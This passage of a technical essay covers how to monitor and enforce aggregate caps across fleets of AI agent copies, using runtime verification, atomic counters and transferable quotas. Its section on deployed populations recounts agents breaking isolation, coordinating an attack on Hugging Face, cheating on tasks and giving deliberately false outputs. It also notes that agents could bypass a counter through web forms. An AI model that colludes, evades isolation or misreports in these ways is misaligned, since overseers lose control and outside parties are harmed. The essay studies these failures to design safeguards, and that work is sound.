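Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become more common, sample from this altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if 10% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate for the original is 0.01%. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original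 model directly. But it requires access to the model's weights, so it isn't a black-box method. They tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

Small changes in wording had large effects. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% after a harmless-looking paraphrase. A safe result for one wording therefore gives little information about a deployment where many people word the same request differently.

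Angell and colleagues also confuse an expected count with a probability in one example. If a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is one a day. The probability of at least one in a day is 63% if the answers are independent, but Angell and colleagues treat it as nearly certain.

An operator can apply importance sampling to shared events without access to the model's weights. Suppose product recalls happen on one day in 1,000, and the operator simulates the whole fleet on 500 recall days and 500 ordinary days. If the fleet exceeds its cap on 200 of the recall days, recalls contribute 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.04% to the overall probability of a violation. An ordinary random sample of 1,000 days would contain about one recall. However, even if the fleet stays within its cap on all 500 ordinary days, the violation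 rate on such days could still be as high as 0.6%, and the calculation covers only the events that the operator thought to simulate.

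## Monitoring and enforcing a cap while copies run

Sampling estimates how often a fleet will break its cap under conditions like those of the test, but it can't show whether a running fleet is about to do so. For that, an operator needs a monitor, a program that reads the copies' traces while they run and reports violations. An enforcer goes further and blocks or changes an action before it takes effect.

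### How traces reach the monitor

*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three ways traces can arrive. In the parallel model, a fixed number of traces arrive together, and the monitor reads one step of each at a time. In the bounded sequential model, traces arrive one after another, up to a known maximum number. The unbounded sequential model has no maximum. A fleet of 1,000 email agents running side by side fits the parallel model. A service that starts a new copy for every customer request, with no end date, is an example of the unbounded sequential model.

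Usually all the traces come from executions of one program. Bonakdarpour, Sánchez and Schneider (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties by Combining Static Analysis and Runtime Verification*, also take them from different agents, or from parts of one global trace. One of their examples is mutual exclusion, which forbids two processes from being in a critical section at the same time. Over a log of the whole system, this is a trace property. Over separate logs, it becomes a hyperproperty:

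∀π. ∀π′. □(¬cs(π) ∨ ¬cs(π′))

where cs means "in the critical section" and π and π′ come from different processes. Bonakdarpour and colleagues argue that this form is useful because merging separate logs into one correctly ordered trace can be difficult or even impossible. An operator who has 1,000 agent logs but no joint log faces the same difficulty.

The formula compares separate logs step by step, so step 500 must refer to the same moment in each. The logs should also have the same length because, as Finkbeiner notes, a comparison of finite traces stops at the end of the shortest one. If one email agent shuts down at noon, a formula that refers to all 1,000 logs at once misses every violation after noon. The operator can prevent this by adding idle steps to the stopped agent's log.

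### What a finite observation can settle

A requirement is monitorable if, whatever the monitor has seen so far, some continuation would settle the verdict permanently. Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) point out in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* that observations of a hyperproperty can grow both when existing traces get longer and when new traces begin.

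In the unbounded model, a monitor can often refute a requirement that uses only "for every trace", but Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that no finite set of traces can confirm one unless every possible set of traces meets it. For example, two logs that show two agents in the critical section at once permanently refute mutual exclusion. If a million logs show no violation, the requirement is still unconfirmed, because the next log may reveal one.

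If the requirement combines "for every trace" with "for some trace", the monitor usually can't determine whether it is met or violated. For example, a requirement might be that whenever one copy leaves a message unanswered, another copy's log contains the answer. The monitor can't report a violation when an answer is missing, because a later log may supply it, and it can't confirm the requirement when all the answers are present, because a later log may contain a new unanswered message. Bonakdarpour and colleagues use an argument of this kind to show that virtually no requirement of this form is monitorable by observation alone.

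Knowing the maximum number of traces solves part of the problem. Once the last trace has arrived and ended, no later log can contain a missing answer, so the monitor can give a verdict.

The monitor can also use a model of the system. Bonakdarpour and colleagues suggest a model that includes every trace the system could produce, and possibly some that it couldn't. If no trace in the model contains the missing answer, the monitor can report a violation without waiting. Chalupa and colleagues build this idea into the specification with generators, functions that construct traces for the monitor to compare with the observed ones. If the model omits a real behaviour, the monitor can raise a false alarm.

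### Means and totals

A limit on a mean over an open-ended population is not monitorable, because quiet logs can always bring the mean back under the limit and busy ones can push it above again. If the limit is 10 messages per copy per day, and n daily logs contain S messages, with S more than 10n, the limit holds again after

S/10 − n

further idle logs, rounded up. Every verdict is therefore provisional, however many logs the monitor has read.

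Availability targets work the same way. *Model Checking Timed Hyperproperties in Discrete-time Systems*, by Bonakdarpour, Prabhakar and Sánchez, names percentage uptime and mean response time as requirements that depend on statistics across all executions. A service that is down for one of its first ten hours can still reach 99% uptime if it runs for another 90 hours without a failure. If the target applies to a 30-day month (720 hours), more than 7.2 hours of downtime proves a violation.

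If the fleet's email cap is 10,000 messages a day, a monitor can establish both violation and compliance. The 10,001st message on Tuesday proves a violation that no later event can undo. If the count is still within the cap at midnight, the monitor can confirm that the fleet complied on Tuesday, because nobody can add a message to that day afterwards. This doesn't establish that the policy would comply on every possible day.

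An operator who wants a monitor to be able to detect violations of a limit on the mean could require that, for every n, the first n daily logs contain at most 10n messages in total. This is stricter than the original limit because it forbids a busy day at the beginning, even if later quiet days would have balanced it.

### What a monitor must store

For a requirement with k "for every trace" quantifiers, the basic algorithm builds an automaton that recognizes violations by k traces. It then runs one instance for each combination of k traces. When a trace grows by a step, the monitor updates every instance that includes that trace, and when a new trace begins, it creates instances that combine the new trace with earlier ones.

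The number of instances can become very large. Mutual exclusion compares two traces, so 1,000 copies require 499,500 instances even if the monitor checks each pair only once. The connection limit of five from the HyperLTL example compares six traces, and there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose six of 1,000 copies.

The requirement determines how much of the earlier traces the monitor must keep. If all copies must give the same sequence of answers, the monitor can store the first trace and compare every later trace with it. If only copies that receive the same requests must give the same answers, the monitor has to store the answers to every sequence of requests it has seen.

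RVHyper, a tool by Finkbeiner and colleagues, reduces the work in three ways. Before monitoring begins, it checks whether the order of the traces matters, whether a trace needs comparing with itself, and whether one reference trace is enough. During monitoring, it can discard a trace if another trace already imposes the same or stricter requirements on future traces. For example, in a conference system where reviewers must see every paper one step after its submission, a trace with submissions at steps 2 and 3 makes a trace with a submission only at step 2 unnecessary. RVHyper can also store traces in a tree, where traces with the same beginning share a path before branching.

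The researchers tested the original tool and an improved version on traces from small hardware circuits, with requirements that compare two traces.

| Circuit | Traces | Time, original version | Time, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR circuit | 1,000 | 16.9 s | 1.6 s |
| Multiplexer | 1,000 | 14.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Counter | 1,636 | 28.7 s | 0.4 s |

These times, averaged over ten runs, show that comparing pairs among a thousand short traces is practical, but not that the same method would work for a requirement relating 201 traces. *Monitoring Hyperproperties With Prefix Transducers* (2023) reports that another monitor quickly processes hundreds of traces, though it keeps all of them in memory, so its memory use depends mainly on their length.

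A monitor can check a cap on a total without any of this machinery if it can observe every message as the copies send it. It only has to store the number sent so far. For a limit of 200 different outside addresses, it stores each new address and reports a violation when it finds the 201st. In both cases, the monitor needs no other information about the past to reach a verdict. The operator may still want to keep the logs, because a count of 10,001 doesn't show which copies sent most of the messages.

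*Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) explains that a central monitor can compare all traces by reading its own memory but creates a single point of failure. The paper therefore studies how to generate both central and decentralized monitors automatically from a specification. A decentralized monitor for the email cap would have to combine partial counts from different places, and any delay in combining them could postpone the alarm until after message 10,001.

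### When an enforcer has to intervene

Preventing a violation may require action well before it happens. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) studies enforcers that watch a system's outputs and replace them when necessary. A good enforcer is sound, meaning that the resulting traces always satisfy the requirement, and transparent, meaning that it leaves the system alone as long as compliance is still possible.

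Coenen and colleagues define that point precisely using losing prefixes. A prefix is losing if no strategy for choosing later outputs can guarantee compliance for all possible future inputs. The enforcer must intervene just before the system produces a losing prefix.

For the email cap alone, an enforcer can count the fleet's messages and block every one after the 10,000th. This is sound because the total never exceeds 10,000, whatever arrives in the inboxes, and transparent because the enforcer blocks nothing until the fleet has sent all 10,000.

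A simple counter that blocks messages only at the cap would intervene too late if the fleet must also send certain messages. Suppose the cap is 10,000 messages a day, and customers may send up to 500 urgent requests a day, each of which the fleet must answer. If no urgent request has arrived yet, the enforcer must block ordinary messages after 9,500. One more ordinary message would not break the cap, but it would leave only 499 messages to answer up to 500 urgent requests.

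For more general requirements, Coenen and colleagues treat the choice of outputs as a game between the enforcer and the environment. They solve the game before the system starts and look up the enforcer's moves while the system runs. In the parallel model, the method works for HyperLTL formulas that use only "for every trace" and whose violations have losing prefixes. But the complexity of preparing the game is triply exponential in the number of traces.

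In the experiments, preparation took much longer than enforcement. In one, the enforcer had to make a program treat two processes alike when sharing a resource between them. Preparing the game for pairs of traces took 313 seconds. The enforcer then processed traces of 10,000 steps in about 0.05 seconds if it didn't need to intervene and 0.15 seconds if it did. With more than two traces, the preparation didn't finish within two hours.

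In the other experiment, traces with the same inputs had to have the same outputs. For a system with one input and one output, preparation took 0.5 seconds for three traces and 66 seconds for eight. Even with eight traces of 10,000 steps, enforcement took about half a second.

If traces arrive one after another with no limit on their number, no algorithm can decide in general whether a sound and transparent enforcer exists. Coenen and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for this case. Their enforcer completes the current session correctly, but a later session may have no solution. The email cap avoids these difficulties because the enforcer can always refuse a message and needs only one number to summarize the past.

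### A central counter

A central counter stores the remaining budget, which starts at 10,000 each day. Before sending messages, a copy submits a request to the counter, which grants or refuses it.

The simplest implementation is unsafe because it reads the budget in one step and updates it in another. Suppose 40 messages remain:

1. Copy A reads 40. It wants to send 30 messages.
2. Copy B reads 40. It wants to send 25.
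3. A sends its 30 messages and writes the new balance, 10.
4. B sends its 25 messages and writes the new balance, 15.

The two copies have sent 55 messages with a budget of 40. The stored balance is also wrong because B's update erased A's, so other copies can send another 15 messages, bringing the excess to 30. The excess grows with the number of copies that read the same balance. If all 1,000 copies read a balance of 50 and each sends 50 messages, the fleet sends 50,000.

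*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) examines such anomalies in systems of several language-model agents. One example is the non-repeatable read, in which an agent reads a value twice and gets different results because something else changed it in between. The paper's detector checks a completed history of operations. Because that history is finite, the detector can always reach a verdict, and a formal proof shows that it is sound and complete for the anomalies it covers. However, it runs after the operations are complete, so it can't stop emails that the copies have already sent.

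An atomic reservation prevents the race by combining the check and the deduction in a single step that no other request can interrupt:

if remaining ≥ m, then subtract m from remaining and grant m messages; otherwise refuse

In the example, A reserves 30 messages and the balance falls to 10. B's request for 25 then fails. B can ask for 10 instead or wait until the next day.

The safety argument again uses an equation that every step preserves:

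remaining + reserved but not yet sent + sent = 10,000

A reservation moves m messages from the first term to the second, and sending a message moves one from the second to the third. No term can become negative, so the copies cannot send more than 10,000 messages. This holds for any number of copies and any order of requests.

The counter must deduct from the budget before a copy sends a message. If copies send first and report afterwards, the counter can't include messages that have been sent but not yet reported. The counter must also save each deduction to permanent storage before it grants the request. Otherwise, if it crashed and restarted from a backup five minutes old, it would grant the budget used in those five minutes a second time.

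Returning unused reservations to the budget needs more care than making them. If a copy reserves 30 messages and then appears to crash, the counter could return them to the budget after ten minutes. But if the copy was only slow and sends its messages in the eleventh minute, after the counter has granted them to another copy, the fleet can exceed the cap by 30. The mail server can prevent this by checking that each reservation is still valid before it delivers a message.

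Reservations also need a date, since a copy could reserve messages on Monday evening and send them on Tuesday in addition to Tuesday's budget. If the cap instead covers a sliding 24-hour window, the counter must restore each message to the budget 24 hours after the copy sends it. Counting from the reservation would be unsafe. If a copy reserved a message at 9:00 and sent it at 17:00, the counter would restore the budget at 9:00 the next morning, eight hours before the message left the window.

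### Checking that the counter works

A monitor can test whether a counter's reservations are atomic by checking that they are linearizable. This means that the results of overlapping operations must match what they would be if the operations had run one at a time in some order. If one operation finished before another began, it must also come first in that order.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues describe a monitor for linearizability and illustrate it with a stack, a data structure that returns the most recently added item first. The monitor keeps a list of states consistent with the calls and results so far. When an operation returns a result, the monitor tries the possible orders of the unfinished operations and discards every state that would have produced a different result. If no state remains, the operations were not linearizable.

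The method can detect the race in the email counter. Suppose one message remains, and copies A and B request it at overlapping times. Whichever request goes first, the second should fail. If the log records both as granted, neither order explains the results, and the monitor reports a violation.

This requirement has the form "for every observed trace there is some sequential trace", which usually prevents a monitor from reaching a verdict. Chalupa and colleagues explain that the monitor can reach one here because it can construct the sequential trace by reordering operations it has already seen, without waiting for a later execution of the system. A finite log has only finitely many such orders, so the monitor can check them all.

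### Local quotas and transfers

Each copy has to wait for a central counter to answer its request before it can act. This matters little for the email fleet, since 10,000 messages a day averages one every 8.6 seconds. It matters more for copies that make thousands of requests per second or must keep working when they can't reach the counter.

Local quotas, such as the 10 messages per copy in the email example, need no communication during the day, but a copy that runs out can't use what another copy has left. Transferable quotas solve this by letting a copy give part of its quota to another.

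On an ordinary day, 150 copies might each have 50 messages to send, and the other 850 might each have two. The total demand is 9,200 messages, which is within the cap.

| Scheme | Messages sent | Unused budget | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | 9,200 | 800 | 9,200 reservations, if each covers one message |
| Fixed local quotas | 3,200 | 6,800 | None |
| Transferable quotas | 9,200 | 800 | 750 transfers, plus the requests for them |

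With fixed quotas, the busy copies send only 1,500 of their 7,500 messages. With transfers, each busy copy needs another 40 messages and can get them from five quiet copies that have eight each to spare, so the 150 busy copies require 750 transfers. A central counter would require 1,000 reservations if every copy knew its needs for the day and reserved them all at once.

The figure of 750 is a best case because it assumes that busy copies can identify which others have quota to spare and that quiet copies can predict they will stay quiet. A copy that gives away quota for eight messages in the morning may need it in the afternoon and have to request it back. If each copy keeps a reserve to avoid this, some of the budget will again go unused.

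During a product recall, 600 copies might each have 50 urgent messages to send, 30,000 in total, while the other 400 have none. A central counter that serves requests in order could let 200 of the busy copies send all their messages and leave the remaining 400 busy copies unable to send any. Fixed quotas let every busy copy send 10 messages, but the total is only 6,000. Transferable quotas can use the full cap of 10,000 and still give each busy copy at least 10. All three schemes enforce the cap, but none ranks messages by importance.

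Distributed databases use related methods, for instance to prevent several warehouses from together selling more stock than exists. Escrow transactions set aside an amount before they complete. The demarcation protocol gives each site a limit and lets one site raise its limit only after another has lowered its own. Bounded counters give each copy of the database the right to use up part of a shared quantity, and the copies can transfer these rights to each other.

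Transfers also work for the connection limit. The operator can give 200 copies one connection token each and let them pass the tokens on. For a limit on the number of different addresses, quotas are safe but can be wasteful. If two copies write to the same new address, each uses one unit of quota, though the fleet has reached only one new address. A central list of addresses would count that address once.

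### Why lost messages cannot break the cap

Copies exchange quotas over a network that may lose, delay or repeat messages. Transferable quotas are still safe as long as no quota is credited twice.

Let B be the cap, qᵢ the unused quota of copy i, and sᵢ the number of emails it has sent. Let L be the total of all transfers that a sender has deducted from its quota but no receiver has credited. This includes transfers that the network has lost. At the start of the day, the quotas add up to B, no copy has sent anything, and L is 0. The claim is that at every step

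(q₁ + … + q_N) + (s₁ + … + s_N) + L = B

The equation holds at the start, and each possible event preserves it:

- When copy i sends an email, qᵢ falls by 1 and sᵢ rises by 1. The copy may do this only if qᵢ is at least 1.
- When copy i gives away m units, qᵢ falls by m and L rises by m. The copy may do this only if qᵢ is at least m.
- When copy j credits the transfer for the first time, L falls by m and qⱼ rises by m.
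- When the network loses or delays a transfer, none of the terms changes, because L already includes it.

None of the terms can be negative, so the total number of emails sent is at most B. This holds regardless of how long transfers take or in what order they arrive. If the network loses every transfer, the fleet wastes budget but stays within the cap.

Crediting the same transfer twice would break the equation. Suppose A and B each have a quota of 10, and A gives 8 to B. B credits the transfer, but its confirmation gets lost, so A sends the transfer again. If B credits it a second time, A has 2 and B has 26, a total of 28 instead of 20.

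The copies can prevent this by numbering their transfers. B keeps a list of the numbers it has credited and ignores repeats, so A can safely resend a transfer until it receives confirmation. B must save the credit and the number together. If it saved only the credit before a crash, it might accept the same transfer again after restarting.

A must not take back the 8 units merely because no confirmation arrives. The original transfer may still reach B, and both copies could then spend the same quota. A can take the units back only after B has confirmed that it hasn't credited the transfer and never will.

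An operator can also duplicate quotas by saving an AI agent's state and starting several copies from it. If the saved state includes an unused quota of 10, five copies have 50 units between them. Reverting an agent to an old snapshot can also restore quota it has already used. The operator can avoid both problems by storing quotas outside the agents' state, for example in the software that delivers their messages. That software must also deduct quota atomically, because an agent may run several tasks in parallel and two of them could otherwise use the same units.

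### What these guarantees depend on

The first condition is that every counted action goes through the counter. For email, the mail server can ensure this by rejecting any message without a valid reservation. A rule in the agent's instructions can't ensure it, because the agent may not follow the rule. An agent with web access might still bypass the server by sending email through an online form. The operator can look for such routes by comparing the counter's records with an independent count. For example, if the company's domain sends 10,400 messages on a day when the counter granted 9,900, at least 500 bypassed the counter.

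The second condition is that every copy is registered. This matters most for local quotas, since an extra copy that starts with its own quota raises the total that the fleet can send. A central counter can serve any number of copies, but it doesn't limit unregistered copies or copies at another provider if they can send without using the counter.

The third condition is that the counted quantity tracks the harm. If the cap is meant to protect the mail system, the number of messages may be a poor measure. Ten thousand messages of 10 kilobytes take up 100 megabytes, while the same number with 20-megabyte attachments take up 200 gigabytes. The operator could count megabytes instead, using the same reservations and proof. But if each message prompts an automatic reply, a fleet that sends 10,000 messages also brings 10,000 replies to the same server, and a counter for outgoing mail doesn't include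 them.

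## What deployed populations of AI agents show

Many of the results so far assume at least one of three things: that the copies act independently, that the operator knows how many there are, and that the quantity the cap counts tracks the harm. These assumptions are about the real deployment, so no proof about a model can establish them, but records of real deployments can show where they fail.

### How many agents run at once

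In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published figures on the agents working inside the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. Both reports rely on Anthropic's own count.

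An online monitor checks each of these agents' actions before it happens. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the logs afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

Checking each action in advance is therefore practical for tens of thousands of copies, and a central counter does less work per request than a monitor that analyses decisions. But a low rate of blocked actions doesn't show that any total stayed within a limit, because a monitor that judges each action separately would allow message 10,001 if the message itself was harmless. Anthropic says it designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

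Future populations could be far larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarize an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI of how many AI chips manufacturers could build from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component. Li and Bye conclude that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions based on cheaper ones. The number of agents that actually run will also depend on how much work there is for them.

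Independence between copies matters more as the population grows. With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation of the total cost is about ten times what it would be if the copies were independent for 10,000 copies, and about 17 times for 30,000.

### Agents that were meant to be isolated

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

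OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a service they all used. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The population was close to many copies of a single policy. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) explains that most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5%.

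The number of attackers doesn't by itself rule out that the agents acted independently. If 20,000 agents each had a 3.5% chance of attacking, about 700 would attack even if none of them knew of the others. The evidence against independence comes from how the attack developed.

Some of the test's tasks were impossible because of a mistake, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these. Many copies therefore had the same reason to cheat at the same time, even before they communicated, much as a product recall gives every email agent a reason to write to customers.

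Communication then strengthened the connection. Over 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Of the 30 agent runs that investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. By the afternoon of July 11, the vast majority of the agents then using the message board were taking part in the attack.

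Tests of single agents can badly underestimate this kind of risk. Suppose they showed that one agent in 10,000 starts an attack. Among 1,200 independent agents, the expected number of attackers would be 0.12. But there is an 11% chance that at least one of the 1,200 starts an attack, so if the first attacker draws in 700 agents, the expected number is about 79, more than 600 times the estimate from single agents.

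Estimates that multiply a single copy's probabilities, or that rely on independent variations cancelling out, would not apply to the agents in this incident. The proofs for connection tokens and transferable quotas would still hold if all the copies worked together to break the cap, because they don't assume independence. They do require every copy to act only through the software that enforces the cap. The isolation of OpenAI's agents also depended on software, and about 1,200 agents got around it.

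A proof about OpenAI's intended design would have had the same weakness, because its model would have contained no connection between the agents.

### Vehicles that all asked at once

Copies can also overload a shared resource without communicating. On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains how its fleet responded.

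Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams during a power failure. All the taxis use the same driving software, which treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and sometimes requests a confirmation check before the car proceeds. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, which created a backlog. Waymo acknowledges that slow responses sometimes added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

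Waymo doesn't give the number of requests, but a made-up example shows how a backlog forms. Suppose the company can answer 40 requests a minute, and the fleet sends 10 a minute on ordinary days and 60 a minute during the outage. During the outage, the backlog grows by 20 requests a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

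This would be hard to predict from ordinary days, when a fleet three times as large would send only 30 requests a minute, still within the limit of 40. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. The company says it is now adapting them to its current scale.

Waymo's response reduced the demand on the shared resource. The company paused the service, told the taxis to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves, which work like the timetable for email agents. It also announced a software update that gives the taxis information about power outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

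### How common such incidents are

These two incidents show that copies of one policy can't be assumed independent, but they don't show how often that assumption fails. Two incidents would be a rate of 2% if 100 comparable deployments ran during this period, but 0.02% if 10,000 did.

Neither case comes from a random sample. Anyone in the street could see the stalled taxis, and OpenAI invited outside investigators after its agents had attacked another company. Copies that coordinate without harming outsiders are less likely to attract attention. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI said its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, before the July case. The investigation did not cover that earlier use.

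The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active and whether different instances colluded. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such investigations would help, but even if developers investigated every serious incident, researchers couldn't calculate a rate without knowing how many deployments ran without one.

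### Who can count the copies

Any count depends on a convention for what one copy is, and researchers don't even agree on what an agent is. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, combines elements of existing definitions.

A company that runs a model on its own servers is best placed to count the model's running copies. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) notes that only AI providers can directly see what people do with their tools. But a provider's records may not list copies in the sense a cap requires. Anthropic, for example, sorts sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, into nine kinds of work, including orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. If one session directs 20 agents, there may be far more running copies than sessions.

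Records that the agents write are a poor basis for a count. On the message board in the July incident, agents chose their own names. METR's investigators mistook part of one name for a project phase, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it referred to an agent. They also found deliberately false outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although every example they saw was small in scale. A total is more reliable if it comes from software that the agents can't alter, such as the mail server.

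Counting copies is harder when they run at several providers. If a customer limited to 1,000 copies starts 600 at each of two providers, each provider sees only 600 and finds no violation. To detect the total of 1,200, the providers would have to share their counts and recognise that both accounts belong to the same customer.

An intermediary such as OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models, can monitor traffic to several providers. Heffernan's *Industrialising Intelligence*, a commentary that also promotes his company's software, describes how OpenRouter classifies the API keys that programs use to call models. OpenRouter labels each key as agentic, human or mixed, based on signals such as how often the key calls tools. This measures traffic rather than the number of copies, because a thousand agents can share one key. It also misses traffic that doesn't go through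 OpenRouter.

No provider can count every copy of a model with openly released weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model without telling the developer or any other provider.

Identifiers would solve part of the problem. Chan and colleagues propose that each instance could carry an identifier that other parties can check. Two providers could then combine their lists without counting an instance twice. A website could refuse agents without an identifier in order to include privately run copies, but some agents without one might pass as people. The website would also need to know who issues the identifiers, since an operator who can create them freely could give the same agent several.

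Other proposals would monitor computing hardware. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that the US government and industry develop verification technologies, build hardware testbeds and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. Such systems could measure how much computing takes place, and an inspector could use this to limit the possible number of copies:

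number of copies ≤ total computing rate / lowest computing rate per copy

The limit depends heavily on the model. In Li and Bye's estimate, the same hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents, or billions of agents that each need less compute. If an inspector knew only the amount of hardware, the limit would have to allow for the model that needs the least compute to do the work. Monitoring also has to distinguish running models from training them, since both can use the same chips.

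| Who counts | What they can count | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | Sessions on its own service | Copies at other providers and private copies |
| An intermediary | Traffic for each key | How many copies share a key, and traffic by other routes |
| Issuers of identifiers | Instances with an identifier | Copies without one |
| Inspectors of data centers | Computing at inspected sites | The exact number of copies, and computing elsewhere |
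| The owner of a shared resource | Every request to that resource | Effects on anything else |

The owner of a shared resource often doesn't need to know how many copies exist. The mail server's connection tokens, for example, work equally well whether requests come from one provider, several providers or private copies of an open model. But setting fixed local quotas requires knowing the number of copies, and a limit on a population share requires either that number or a representative sample.

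Enforcing a cap at the shared resource works only if the resource has an owner who can refuse requests, as a mail server does. If thousands of agents post on different websites to influence an election, each website can limit its own traffic, but nobody controls access to public opinion as a whole.

### When the count misses the harm

A correct count can still be a poor measure of harm. During the San Francisco outage, Fortune (2025) spoke to a resident who saw five Waymo taxis crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Five vehicles would hardly change a count for the whole fleet. To prevent this kind of congestion, Waymo would need a separate limit for each intersection, based on its size and the other traffic.

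The arrangement of the vehicles matters too. Stanford CIS points out that some of the taxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular vehicles first. A company that treats each vehicle as independent may find this difficult, and the number of vehicles at the intersection doesn't show which one has to move first.

Road traffic is also harder to control than email. An enforcer can always refuse to send a message, but a taxi that it stops in the road still takes up space. The enforcer therefore has to act while the taxi can still reach a place to park.

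The July incident raises a different difficulty, which is that adding up each agent's separate achievements would miss part of their combined effect. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

The attack resembles the secret-sharing example from the theory of hyperproperties more than it resembles the email cap. One agent's discovery may be harmless until others combine it with theirs, and ten agents that make the same discovery contribute no more than one. A cap on messages would have limited how much the agents could share, but a few informative messages can matter more than thousands of routine ones. A cap on running agents would not have helped unless it had been very strict, since only about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the attack.

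Computing use is easy to measure but can also be misleading. Models read and write text in units called tokens, which providers routinely count. According to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, cited by Heffernan, more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter come from cached prompts, which are text the agents have already processed. A cap on all tokens would therefore mostly limit rereading. An agent could also send a harmful message using far fewer tokens than it takes to reread a long contract.

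### Limits on combined activity in law

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Regulators may also consider the number of users when they decide whether other models pose systemic risk. These criteria determine which developers have additional duties, but they don't limit how many copies of a model may run at once.

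The Institute for Progress proposes thresholds for the combined amount of certain kinds of automated AI research. Policymakers would identify which kinds are likely to pose severe risks and decide how much of each is acceptable. If developers exceeded a threshold, incentives would encourage them to shift resources to other work, such as running models and developing applications. This could reduce dangerous research while increasing the total number of running copies. It is still a proposal, and each threshold would need a measurable definition of the activity it covers.

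US commodity regulation already combines the positions of separate accounts that behave alike. A position limit is a counting constraint that caps how many contracts a trader may hold in a commodity. Traders could avoid the limit by spreading their contracts over several accounts, so the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sets rules for adding positions together.

A trader must generally count the positions of any account or entity whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10% (Willkie 2016, a law firm's summary of the rules). In 2016 the CFTC added a requirement that traders count their proportional share of positions in accounts and pools with "substantially identical trading strategies", however small their ownership.

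Suppose the limit is 5,000 contracts. Twenty investment pools follow the same strategy and hold 4,000 contracts each, and a trader owns 8% of every pool but doesn't control their trading. Each pool is within the limit. Under the general rule, the trader's holdings don't count because 8% is below the threshold. Under the additional requirement, the trader's share is

20 × 8% × 4,000 = 6,400 contracts

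which exceeds the limit.

The rule resembles an aggregate cap on copies of one policy because it depends on similar behaviour as well as ownership. But according to a paper by the law firm Sidley, it applies to a person who holds or controls trading in more than one account or pool. If 500 unrelated customers use the same AI trading agent and each holds 100 contracts, together they hold 50,000, and none has to count the others' positions. A regulator might argue that the agent's developer controls the trading in all 500 accounts, but the developer could reply that each customer decides whether to use the agent.

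Anyone applying the rule to AI agents would also have to decide when two strategies are substantially identical. Copies of one model may trade differently because their customers give them different instructions, and agents based on different models may make almost the same trades.

CFTC staff later narrowed the requirement in practice. Under relief extended in 2019, it applies only when someone holds positions in several accounts in a deliberate attempt to get around the limits, according to the National Law Review. Three financial industry associations, FIA, MFA and SIFMA AMG (2025), called this relief necessary and appropriate shortly before it was due to expire on August 12, 2025.

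The relief makes violations harder to establish from trading records, because a list of positions doesn't show why someone holds them. It also excludes accounts that act alike without planning to avoid the limit. Five hundred copies of a trading agent that all react to the same news could be excluded for this reason, even though their combined trades would affect the market as much as a deliberate scheme.
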